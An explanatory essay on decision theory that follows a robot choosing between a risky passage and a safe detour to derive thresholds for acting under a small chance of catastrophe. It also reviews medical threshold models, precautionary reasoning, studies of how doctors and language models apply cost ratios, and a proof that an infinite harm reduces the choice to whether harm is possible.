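# When the exact probability of a catastrophe stops mattering to an agent's choice

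## What does an agent weigh when an action might cause harm?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, which may be a person, a company or a robot, should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each possible action, the agent assigns a number to how good each outcome would be, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat developed the groundwork in probability in the seventeenth century, and Daniel Bernoulli introduced utility in 1738. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from a few postulates about rational preference.

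The rule is hard to apply when one of the outcomes is a catastrophe. Most catastrophes are rare, so there is little data on how probable they are, and the sum multiplies that uncertain estimate by a very large number. In some decisions, though, the agent doesn't need the exact probability, only whether the catastrophe can happen.

### States, actions and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the parts of a decision with an umbrella. Someone setting out on a long walk can take it or leave it at home; these are the available actions. Whether it rains is the state, meaning a fact outside the walker's control that affects how things turn out. An action and a state together produce an outcome, and the utility of an outcome is a number for how good it is. Where the action has no influence on the state, the expected utility of an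 action a is

EU(a) = sum over states s of P(s) × u(s, a)

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

The encyclopedia entry then changes the utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The outcomes keep the same order, with free and dry at the top and wet at the bottom, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. Adding the same constant to every utility changes no decision, and neither does multiplying them all by the same positive number. The zero point can therefore go anywhere, and when the subject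 is harm it is convenient to put it at "nothing went wrong" and count costs, which are utilities with the sign reversed.

### The passage and the detour

A robot has to get to the far side of a building. It can go through a short passage that may hold a hazard, such as an open shaft, or take a detour. The detour carries no risk, but the robot loses c in time and battery. If it takes the passage, it loses nothing if the passage is clear and L if the hazard is there, with L larger than c.

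| Cost of each action | Hazard present | Passage clear |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the passage | L | 0 |
| Take the detour | c | c |

If p is the robot's probability that the hazard is there, entering has an expected loss of pL and the detour has a certain loss of c. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore enters when pL is less than c. The detour is a risk-free option, meaning an available action whose probability of catastrophe is exactly zero. Many real decisions don't include a risk-free option.

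### What a sensor reading does to p

The robot cannot see the state directly. It has a sensor, and the sensor's output is its observation. Before any reading the robot assigns the hazard some probability, the prior. It also needs to know how probable a given reading would be if the hazard were there, and how probable if it were not; statisticians call these figures likelihoods. Bayes' rule combines them. It takes its name from Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject came out after his death, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* writes it in a form equivalent to this:

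P(hazard | reading) = P(reading | hazard) × P(hazard) / P(reading)

The left-hand side is the posterior probability, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The denominator is the overall probability of getting that reading, summed over both states.

Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the sensor is right 85 per cent of the time in either state. The robot takes a reading, and it comes back "clear". If the hazard is there, a "clear" reading is a mistake and has probability 0.15. The posterior is

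0.15 × 0.5 / (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) = 0.15

The first "clear" reading lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.15. A second "clear" reading, with an error independent of the first, lowers it to 0.0225 / 0.745, or about 0.03.

If L is 100 and c is 10, the passage has an expected loss of 15 after one clear reading, so the robot should take the detour. After a second clear reading, the expected loss falls to 3, so the robot should enter the passage.

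The 85 per cent comes from the tiger problem, a small test case in Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998). An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward scores 10, opening the tiger's door scores −100, and listening scores −1 and locates the tiger correctly 85 per cent of the time. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if the probability of a tiger behind it is below 0.10, and otherwise listen. If the agent has heard the tiger once on the left, the right-hand door is probably safe, but opening it scores 8.5 − 15 = −6.5 on average, which is worse than the −1 for listening. If it has heard the tiger twice on the left, opening the right-hand door scores about 6.7 on average.

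In both cases, the tiger is most probably on the left. An agent that kept only its best guess could not tell the two situations apart, and it would open the door too early. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this kind of agent and reject it as insufficient in general, because an agent has to account for how uncertain it is. A lost agent may do better to ask for directions than to act on its best guess about where it is.

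### What the robot can forget

So the robot needs its posterior. Does it need anything else from its observations, such as the raw readings or their order?

It needs neither. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, derives this for an agent that acts once, knows the prior and the likelihoods, and cares only about its average utility. A policy assigns an action a(o) to each possible observation o, and its average utility is

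sum over o of P(o) × [ sum over s of P(s | o) × u(s, a(o)) ]

The agent can choose a(o) separately for each observation, so it maximises the whole expression by maximising each bracket. Within a bracket, the observation affects an action's value only through the posterior, P(s | o), so two observations that lead to the same posterior have the same best action. This makes the posterior a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent who knows it can discard the data without making a worse choice.

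The readings "clear, hazard, clear" give the robot a posterior of 0.15, the same as a single "clear", because one "hazard" reading cancels one "clear". A robot that has taken those three readings should therefore act the same way as one that has taken only the single "clear". The result also holds for agents that act repeatedly. These are usually modeled with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the state changes at random in response to the agent's actions and the agent gets only indirect signs of it. Researchers in that field call the posterior over states a belief, and Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, given the current belief, no further data about the past would raise the agent's expected reward.

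The sufficiency result is consistent with some decisions using only part of the posterior. But an agent cannot safely discard any part before the utilities are known. If two posteriors differ, they assign different probabilities to some set of states, say 0.30 and 0.31. If the agent is offered a bet that pays 1 if the true state is in that set, at a price of 0.305, it should refuse under the first posterior and accept under the second.

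In some single decisions, every change in the posterior changes the best action. Suppose the robot must report a number r, with a penalty of (1 − r)² if the hazard is there and r² if it is not. The expected penalty is lowest at r = p, so the best report changes whenever p does. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, and *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents* (2021) states generally that under such a utility function the rational action is to report one's true beliefs.

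Most decisions don't require that much detail. The robot at the passage has two actions, so it only needs to know whether pL exceeds c. In a well-known class of control systems, those with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the mean of the posterior is provably enough to act on. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) cites this case and adds that in many other systems the spread matters too, because gathering information first may be worthwhile. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) work out another case in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, in which an agent has two actions and its cost is the squared distance between where it ends up and a target in the plane. With three numbers computed from its observations, the agent can pick the better action for every possible target without reconstructing the hidden state.

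Savings like these are worth looking for because working with full posteriors takes a lot of computation. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that finding an exactly optimal policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is finite, so in practice no known method is fast on all large problems. With an unlimited number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every instance.

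### How probable, too probable, or possible at all

The crudest summary of a posterior that might still be useful is the list of states it does not rule out. This is the support of the distribution, the set of states to which it gives positive probability. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, write it as

supp(μ) = { x : μ(x) > 0 }

for a discrete distribution μ. (With continuous states the definition needs more care, because a single point can belong to the support and still have probability zero.)

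Probabilities can change a lot while the support stays the same. In another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent is somewhere in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, which it would recognise, and the other three look identical. At the start, each of those three has probability one third. The agent tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It tries east again, still without seeing the goal, and they become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the far end, but the support has not changed, because any move can fail and so only the goal is ruled out. Bayes' rule removes a state from the support only when the agent's observations would have been impossible in that state.

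We can ask three questions about the robot's hazard: how probable it is, whether its probability exceeds some level, and whether it is possible at all. Engineers who verify safety-critical systems already distinguish these questions. PRISM is a probabilistic model checker, a program that takes a mathematical model of a system with random behaviour and computes how probable an event is. PRISM's *The P operator* documents how a user can type "P=?" to get the probability itself, or give a bound such as "P<0.1" to get true or false. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), which describes a similar program, gives a typical bounded query, which asks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is less than 0.1.

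Asking whether an event is possible amounts to asking whether its probability is above zero, but specialists treat this as a separate kind of problem. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (2009) distinguishes quantitative questions, about the value of a probability, from qualitative ones, about whether it is 0 or 1. Researchers studied the qualitative questions first, and computers can generally answer them more efficiently, often as a first step before the numerical calculations.

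The support is enough to show that the robot loses something, on average, by not knowing whether the hazard is there. Meng and colleagues compare an agent that has only its observations with one that sees the true state. With finitely many states, the first does as well on average as the second exactly when some single action is best in every state in the support. The robot has no such action while it can rule out neither state, because the detour is best if the hazard is there and the passage is best if it is not. The size of the loss depends on p. Meng and colleagues' formula for two actions gives the loss as the smaller of p(L − c) and (1 − p)c. With L at 100 and c at 10, that is 8.5 after one clear reading and about 2.7 after two.

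The choice also depends on p. The robot should take the detour after one clear reading and the passage after two, even though the hazard is still possible in both cases. A robot that checked only whether harm was possible would take the detour both times, and after the second reading it would give up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 3.

In other settings, only the support of the agent's belief matters, meaning the set of states it gives nonzero probability. Junges and colleagues study agents that must reach a goal with probability one and enter a bad state with probability zero. Whether a policy can achieve this depends only on the belief's support. Schomaker (2016), in *Caveats on Bayesian and hidden-Markov models*, treats a deadly snake bite as infinitely bad, so the agent needs to know only whether the posterior is zero. Under what conditions is the mere possibility of harm enough to settle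 a decision?

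## How does the tolerable probability of harm fall as the cost of harm rises?

If the cost of a harm is finite, the robot has to know whether the harm is probable enough to justify a detour, not just whether it is possible. How probable it has to be depends on the cost.

### The threshold for the passage

The passage and the detour are equally good when pL, the expected loss from entering, equals c, the cost of the detour. That happens when p equals

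p* = c / L

The threshold probability, p*, is the probability of harm at which taking precautions and going ahead are equally good. The robot should take the detour when the probability of harm is above p* and enter when it is below. With c at 10 and L at 100, p* is 0.1, so the robot should turn back at 0.15, after one clear reading, and go in at 0.03, after two.

De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, analyses almost the same decision, borrowed from the psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle. A walker returning to camp sees the grass moving and can either cross it, risking a snake bite, or take a longer route. De Lara assigns a cost g to crossing even when there is no snake, so the threshold becomes (c − g) / (L − g). If a clear passage costs a robot 2, with c and L as before, p* is 8/98, or about 0.08.

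Medicine has a more general version. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient without further tests. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. There are four possible outcomes, with utilities U1 for treating a patient who has the disease, U2 for treating one who doesn't, U3 for leaving a sick patient untreated and U4 for leaving a healthy one alone. If p is the probability of disease,

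EU(treat) = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

EU(don't treat) = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Let B = U1 − U3, the net benefit of treating someone who is sick, and H = U4 − U2, the net harm of treating someone who is healthy. The two expected utilities are equal when pB = (1 − p)H, which gives

p* = 1 / (1 + B/H)

For the robot, "treat" corresponds to "take the detour" and "disease" to "hazard". The detour has utility −c whether or not the hazard is present, so U1 and U2 are both −c. Entering gives U3 = −L if the hazard is present and U4 = 0 if it is absent. So B is L − c and H is c, which makes 1 + B/H equal to L/c, and p* is c/L again. B is slightly less than L because the robot loses c by taking the detour even when this saves it from the hazard. A treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm therefore has a threshold of one in ten, not one in nine.

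Both formulas assume that the utilities stay the same when p changes. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that doctors can violate this assumption without noticing. If "disease" means a recurrent blood clot, and the treatment's benefit is preventing recurrent clots, the clot is counted twice, once in the probability and once in the utilities. They instead treat the underlying condition as certain and set a threshold for the risk of a clot, equal to the treatment's harm divided by the fraction of clots it prevents. If a drug seriously harms 2 per cent of patients and prevents half of all clots, and a clot is as bad as the drug's harm, the doctor should prescribe the drug when the risk of a clot is above 4 per cent.

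With c fixed at 10, the robot's threshold falls in proportion as L rises:

| Cost of the hazard, L | Threshold, p* | Clear readings in a row needed to enter, from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 3 |
| One million | 0.00001 | 7 |
| One billion | 0.00000001 | 11 |

The last column uses the sensor that is right 85 per cent of the time. Each clear reading divides the odds of a hazard by about 5.7, so when L grows a thousandfold, the robot needs only about four more clear readings. This holds only if the sensor's errors are independent. If it cannot detect a certain kind of shaft, even eleven readings will all miss it.

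### How wrong can the robot be about p?

An error in p changes the robot's choice only if it moves p across p*. Suppose L is one million, so that p* is 0.00001, and the robot estimates the probability of a hazard at 0.03. If that estimate is a thousand times too high, the true probability is 0.00003, and the detour is still the right choice. Entering would be the right choice only if the estimate were more than 3,000 times too high. If L were 1,000, an estimate four times too high would be enough.

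In this sense the exact probability matters less as the cost rises, but only for hazards well above the threshold. Take a hazard whose probability might be one in a million or might be one in 10,000. When L is 100 the robot can ignore the difference, because it should enter either way. When L is one million the expected loss from entering is 1 in one case and 100 in the other, and the robot needs to know which it faces. A higher cost moves the need for precision down to smaller probabilities, where there is usually less data. (A robot that knows p only within bounds can still decide if the whole range lies on one side of p*.)

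The robot can use the same reasoning to decide when to take another reading. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two probability thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test only between them. Suppose one more sensor reading costs the robot 1. With L at 100, the reading is worth taking when p is between about 0.03 and 0.34. With L at one million, the range is about 0.000003 to 0.00005. If p is 0.03 and L is one million, the robot should skip the reading, because even a "clear" result would leave p at about 0.005, hundreds of times the tolerable probability.

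### No finite cost brings the threshold to zero

However large L is, c/L is still a positive number. So two statements are true together:

- For every positive p, there is some L that forbids entry. Any L above c/p will do. If the hazard has a probability of one in a trillion, the robot should stay out once L passes 10 trillion.
- For every finite L, there is some positive p that permits entry. Any p below c/L will do. If L is one billion, the robot should enter at a probability of one in a billion, because the expected loss is 1 and the detour costs 10.

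If we fix p and let L grow without limit, pL also grows without limit, and the robot eventually takes the detour. If we instead fix L and let p shrink towards zero, pL shrinks to zero as well, and the robot eventually enters. If both change at once, the result depends on how fast each one changes. For example, if p halves every time L doubles, pL stays the same. There is therefore no general answer to what an agent should do about a tiny probability of an enormous harm, because the agent needs to know p and L, or at least their product.

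No finite L makes the robot avoid hazards at every positive probability, but a designer can choose one that works if the robot will only ever encounter a finite number of different posteriors. Any L above c divided by the smallest positive posterior then makes the robot avoid every hazard with a positive posterior.

### The price of looking only at the sign

Suppose the robot doesn't estimate p at all and follows the sign-only rule: avoid an action if its posterior probability of catastrophe is positive, however small, and allow it if that probability is zero. Above p* the rule gives the same choice as maximising expected utility. Below p* it makes the robot pay c to avoid an expected loss of only pL, so each decision wastes

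c − pL

Let c be 10, L one million and p one in ten million. Entering has an expected loss of 0.1, so each detour wastes 9.9. Over 1,000 such encounters, the robot loses 10,000 to detours to avoid an expected loss of 100. The chance that it would meet even one hazard in those encounters is about one in 10,000.

The opposite mistake can be far worse. A robot that enters when p is above the threshold loses pL − c on average, which is 29,990 for a single decision at p = 0.03. An unnecessary detour never wastes more than 10. One wrong entry at p = 0.03 therefore loses as much, on average, as about 3,000 unnecessary detours when p is one in ten million.

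This gives a robot with poor information some reason to follow the sign-only rule even when the cost of harm is finite. Suppose p is 0.03 in some passages and one in ten million in the rest, and the robot cannot tell them apart. Always taking the detour is better on average than always entering if more than about one passage in 3,000 is dangerous. If nearly all the passages are safe, or if the robot can learn to sort them, the detours are a waste.

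Sometimes following the rule sacrifices nothing. Suppose the robot starts from a prior of 0.5, can take only one reading, and faces an L of one million. A "clear" reading leaves p at 0.15, far above the threshold, so the robot should take the detour whatever the sensor shows. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) argue in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* that regulators are often in this position. They use signal detection theory, a method for deciding how much evidence to require before acting, given how bad a missed harm and a false alarm would each be. When a missed harm is bad enough, intervening every time gives the lowest expected loss.

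Kaivanto and Kwon argue that the weak form of the precautionary principle is a simple substitute for a cost calculation and leads to the same decisions. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, states should not put off cost-effective measures just because the science is uncertain. Kaivanto and Kwon say this principle also corrects for scientists' habit of using one fixed standard of evidence whatever is at stake. A stricter form, which they call super-strong, blocks an activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Read literally, this form requires certainty, as the sign-only rule does, and it can be just as wasteful when a regulator has good reason to put the probability of harm well below the threshold.

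### Living with false alarms

When the threshold is low, most precautions turn out to have been unnecessary. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculate the threshold for Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy raises false alarms until the villagers stop coming. They assume that responding costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, and that a wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The threshold is 60/600, or 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10 per cent likely. Up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false without leaving the villagers worse off for responding every time.

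In the fable they give up after two or three. Roulston and Smith, who study weather forecasts, therefore add the audience to the calculation. If a fraction q of people act on a warning, the expected cost of issuing one is

qC + (1 − q)pL

where C is the cost of protective action. As long as q is constant, the best threshold for a warning is still C/L, because the warning helps exactly when C is less than pL. But if false alarms make people stop listening, the forecaster should hold out for a higher probability.

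In the simplest version of the model, all forecast probabilities are equally common and the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold. When protection is very cheap compared with the loss, the best threshold is then about 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. In another version, C/L is 0.01 and false alarms reduce compliance only slightly. The best threshold is then about 0.30, and using it instead of 0.01 cuts the expected cost by more than half. The gain shrinks to less than 5 per cent when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms.

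A forecaster who warned at every positive probability of harm would warn all the time, and in Roulston and Smith's model nobody would comply. So the sign-only rule defeats itself when the person applying it depends on others to act. The robot doesn't have this problem because it carries out its own decisions.

Animals also act on their own alarms, many of which are false. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explains this with the smoke detector principle. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast because one that missed a fire would be much worse. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise that may be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and the animal would lose the equivalent of 10,000 in an attack. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal should flee whenever the probability of a lion is above 1 per cent. Nesse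 concludes that 99 per cent of its responses will be false alarms, but that figure applies only to noises right at the threshold. An animal that also flees from louder and more convincing noises will be right more often.

Nesse applies the principle to fever, pain, cough and anxiety, which he treats as defences that do little harm themselves and protect against occasional disasters. The principle helps explain why doctors can often suppress these defences with drugs safely, and why doing so is sometimes dangerous. For example, a patient can get pneumonia after surgery if medication suppresses coughing too much.

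Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) show in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* that an animal that must repeatedly decide whether to flee can do best by fleeing less readily when predators are more common. In their model, an animal uses one unit of energy in each period and gains two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is there, or if its energy runs out, and it can reproduce once it has saved ten units. As the probability of a predator rose from 0.05 to 0.2, the best policy was to demand a stronger sign of danger before fleeing.

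This is because fleeing uses energy, which the animal must later replace under the same danger. More predators make that energy more dangerous to replace. In the robot's terms, c rises with p, so no fixed ratio c/L can serve as the threshold. The model gives the usual result if fleeing leaves the animal's reserves unchanged. An animal should also flee readily if the danger is likely to pass soon.

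De Lara considers a different kind of repetition, in which the walker doesn't know how common snakes are and can find out only by crossing the grass. De Lara proves that the best plan switches at most once. The walker crosses until a bite makes crossing no longer worthwhile, if one ever does, and then always takes the detour, because the detour provides no new information that could change the decision. Since the walker stops right after a bite, the walker also tends to end up overestimating a rare danger. These results assume that bites are painful but not fatal, so they don't extend to catastrophes, which an agent can't survive several times to learn how common they are.

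### Do doctors and language models follow the threshold?

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested whether people really choose this way in *How do physicians decide to treat*, a study of 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. In three of the case descriptions, a patient had a 50 per cent chance of a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), and only the ratio of the treatment's benefit to its harm changed. At a ratio of 10, the threshold is about 9 per cent, and all the participants chose to treat. At a ratio of 3, it is 25 per cent, and 98 per cent chose to treat. At a ratio of 1, it is 50 per cent, and only 39 per cent chose to treat.

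Three cases about acute myeloid leukaemia followed the same pattern. In the case with the highest ratio, 88 per cent chose to treat, compared with 66 per cent in the middle case and 20 per cent in the case with the lowest ratio. In these cases, however, the risk of relapse also varied.

So the participants responded to the ratio, but it is less clear whether they used the threshold from expected utility. Djulbegovic and colleagues found that a model combining that threshold with intuition and anticipated regret predicted the choices better, even though they had told participants what the calculation recommended. But in the embolism case with a ratio of 1, the probability of disease was exactly at the threshold, where treating and not treating have equal expected utility. The analysis counted only those who treated as agreeing with expected utility, which understated how well the theory fit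 the choices.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on six small, downloadable language models. The researchers first asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. Then they presented the same case with a cost for each kind of mistake. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, offering support has the lower expected cost once the probability of dropping out exceeds 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

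When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had given in the same answer. Their probabilities also shifted once the costs appeared, though the evidence about the student had not changed. For three of the models, writing out their reasoning first reduced contradictions to 5 to 8 per cent of choices. Training on worked examples reduced them to below 2 per cent for familiar kinds of problem, but it helped less when the costs came in an unfamiliar form.

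Other experiments with small models suggest that they respond more to the wording of an instruction than to its numbers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told models to answer a question only if their probability of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line offering "I abstain" as a reply raised the share of abstentions from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstentions, but the share fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon supplied the probability that their answer was correct.

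Results for more capable models are better, though mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that a range of models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty for a wrong answer was so high that they should mostly have declined. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models accepted or refused contracts roughly as a rational agent would, given their own estimates of success. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models thresholds of 33, 20, 10 and 5 per cent, expressed as probabilities, costs or bets. Of the three models whose thresholds they compare in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed levels. Weaker models chose differently depending on how the same problem was framed.

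Emergency medicine shows why a model needs to be told how bad each kind of error is. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalysed a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had recognised only 48 per cent of emergencies. The model reportedly behind it was good at ranking patients by how likely they were to need emergency care. When the researchers told that model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught about 50 per cent more emergencies, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from an unstated threshold that required too high a probability of an emergency before referring a patient.

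GPT-5.4 followed the stated cost ratios closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme ratios such as 100 to 1. At 100 to 1, the threshold is about 1 per cent, still roughly a thousand times the robot's threshold when L is one million.

There is little evidence on how models choose at probabilities that low. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that most leading models of 2026 come close to maximising expected value, and that Claude Opus 5 is more cautious than the rest. The study used only gambles with even odds and left very small probabilities of extreme outcomes to later work.

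## Why does an infinite cost leave only the question whether harm is possible?

The threshold c/L is above zero for every finite L, so a robot facing a finite cost should go ahead when the probability of harm is low enough. An infinite cost removes the threshold. Lambert Schomaker makes this argument in a few paragraphs of a paper on handwriting recognition, dated 2009 and published in 2016.

### The primate and the snake

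Schomaker's wider complaint is about pattern-recognition programs that estimate every term of Bayes' rule from data. He imagines a young primate that wants to survive and meets a hissing, rattling snake. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a bite is

P(bite | snake) = P(snake | bite) × P(bite) / P(snake)

If the primate worked like one of these programs, it would have to estimate each term on the right by counting. For P(snake), it would explore and record how many of the things it met were snakes. For P(bite), it would interact with as many kinds of thing as possible and count its bites. For P(snake | bite), it would record after each bite whether a snake was responsible, and it would need many snake bites for a reliable estimate.

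No newborn has data like this, and an animal that tried to collect it would probably die before it could use it. Real animals often learn from a single bad experience. But this is an objection to estimating probabilities by counting, not to Bayes' rule. A primate could get a usable prior without being bitten, by inheriting a wariness of snakes or watching what happens to other primates. Schomaker accepts that a system can behave exactly as Bayes' rule requires without computing the formula.

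He then separates the formula's numerator from its denominator. If the snake may bite, rattle or do something else, all three posteriors have the same denominator, P(snake), so the primate can find the most likely behaviour by comparing the numerators. If these are 0.002 for biting, 0.010 for rattling and 0.008 for anything else, rattling is the most likely. The probability of a bite is 0.002 divided by the sum of the numerators, 0.020, which is 0.1.

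The likeliest behaviour is not much use to the primate, because it is the bite that could kill it. Schomaker therefore multiplies the probability of a bite by its utility:

u′ = P(bite | snake) × U(bite)

If a snake's bite means death, and death has an infinite cost, then u′ is minus infinity whether the probability of a bite is 0.1 or one in a billion. Any probability above zero is therefore a reason to get away from the snake, however unlikely it is to bite.

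Schomaker concludes that only P(snake | bite) is left of the original formula, and that even this reduces to the yes-or-no logical question of whether there is anything that bites and is a snake.

He grants that the example is extreme. When software checks signatures for bank fraud, a miss has a finite cost, and he says the decision to use the software depends on its error rates and how much risk the bank can take.

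### The prior matters too

The claim that only P(snake | bite) remains needs correcting. The posterior, P(bite | snake), equals P(snake | bite) × P(bite) / P(snake). P(snake) is positive, since the primate is looking at a snake, so dividing by it doesn't affect whether the posterior is zero. The posterior is therefore positive only if P(snake | bite) and P(bite) are both positive.

If both figures come from the same count of bites, the mistake does no harm. A primate that has recorded a bite from a snake has recorded a bite, so its estimate of P(bite) is positive as well. The two can come apart when they have different sources. A robot might get its likelihoods from the sensor's manual and its prior from a floor plan. Suppose the plan shows, beyond any doubt, that the passage lies on solid rock and cannot contain a shaft. The sensor reads "hazard", which it would do 85 per cent of the time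 if a shaft were there. The posterior is

0.85 × 0 / (0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × 1) = 0

A robot that checked only whether the likelihood was positive would take the detour for nothing.

Schomaker's logical question comes closer than his formula because it requires the same thing to be a snake and to bite. But it is still too broad, since the primate needs to know whether the snake in front of it could bite, and it may be able to recognise a harmless species. The primate also needs an escape route that cannot kill it. If there are other snakes in the long grass, fleeing has an expected utility of minus infinity too.

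### The sign-only rule as a proposition

An agent chooses once from a finite number of actions. One outcome, the catastrophe, has utility −∞. For each action a, let p(a) be the posterior probability of catastrophe if the agent takes it, and let m(a) be the average utility if no catastrophe follows. Assume that:

- at least one available action is risk-free, with p(a) = 0;
- every other cost and benefit is finite, and so is every average m(a);
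- zero times infinity counts as zero;
- the agent can recognise when p(a) is zero.

Then the agent maximises expected utility by rejecting every action with positive p(a) and choosing the remaining action with the highest m(a).

To prove this, write the expected utility of an action as

EU(a) = p(a) × (−∞) + (1 − p(a)) × m(a)

If p(a) is positive, the first term is −∞ and the second is finite, so expected utility is −∞. If p(a) is zero, the first term is zero and expected utility is m(a), which is finite. At least one action is risk-free, so an action with a positive p(a) can never be the best. The agent should therefore take the risk-free action with the highest m(a).

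The proof doesn't use the agent's ability to recognise zero. The agent needs that ability to follow the rule.

Under this rule, the agent can ignore the size of p(a), but it still has to estimate some ordinary probabilities. Suppose the robot has two safe detours. One always costs 10. The other costs 4, unless a door is locked, in which case it costs 30. If the door is locked 10 per cent of the time, the second detour costs 6.6 on average, so it is better. If the door is locked more than about 23 per cent of the time, the first is better.

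An infinite cost also changes which sensors are worth having. With the sensor that is right 85 per cent of the time, eleven clear readings in a row reduce the probability of a shaft from 0.5 to about five in a billion. That was low enough to enter when L was one billion. When L is infinite, no number of clear readings is enough, because they could all be wrong. The robot will take the detour whatever this sensor shows, so a reading has no value to it.

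A sensor that never misses a shaft would let the robot go in after a single "clear" reading, even if it gave a false alarm in 30 per cent of safe passages. It could not read "clear" with a shaft there, so that reading would bring p to zero. The false alarms would cause some unnecessary detours.

### What each condition is for

If no action is risk-free, every action has an expected utility of −∞, whether its chance of catastrophe is one in a billion or nine in ten. The agent then needs some other way to choose.

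If an action could also lead to an infinite benefit, its expected utility would include ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Requiring each benefit to be finite prevents this when there are finitely many outcomes, but with infinitely many, the average benefit can still be infinite. This happens in the St Petersburg game, where a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The proposition therefore also requires m(a) to be finite.

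The rule that zero times infinity equals zero is a convention. In calculus the product has no fixed value, because when one quantity shrinks to zero and another grows without limit, their product can approach any value. Probability theory usually sets the product to zero, as do Hájek and Jackson in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* when they discuss Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God. Without the convention, the expected utility of the detour would be undefined, and the agent would have no grounds for preferring the detour. An agent can avoid the multiplication by adding up only the outcomes that have positive probability.

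If the agent cannot tell whether the probability of harm is zero, it may reject every action to avoid a hazard that does not exist, or accept one that could kill it. Schomaker notes that an estimate of zero may mean that an event is impossible or only that the agent has seen too few cases.

An event with probability zero can still be possible. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a radium atom decaying at exactly noon. Since the atom could decay at any instant, the probability that it decays at exactly noon is zero, but it could still decay then. When a catastrophe is possible but has probability zero, the sign-only rule permits an action that could cause it.

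The proposition also assumes that probabilities are ordinary real numbers. Some philosophers allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than every positive real number. Hájek and Jackson point out that an infinitesimal probability might cancel an infinite utility. The agent would then have to compare sizes again, even though the probability of catastrophe was positive.

Under these conditions, an infinite harm ranks the options more clearly than an infinite reward does. Hájek and Jackson explain that if salvation has infinite utility, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on God has infinite expected utility too, because half of infinity is still infinity. Betting on God outright is therefore only tied for best. With an infinite harm, the tie is between the worst options. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the passage and the detour has an expected utility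 of −∞, the same as if it simply entered the passage, so taking the detour is strictly better than either.

### Ruin as an absorbing barrier

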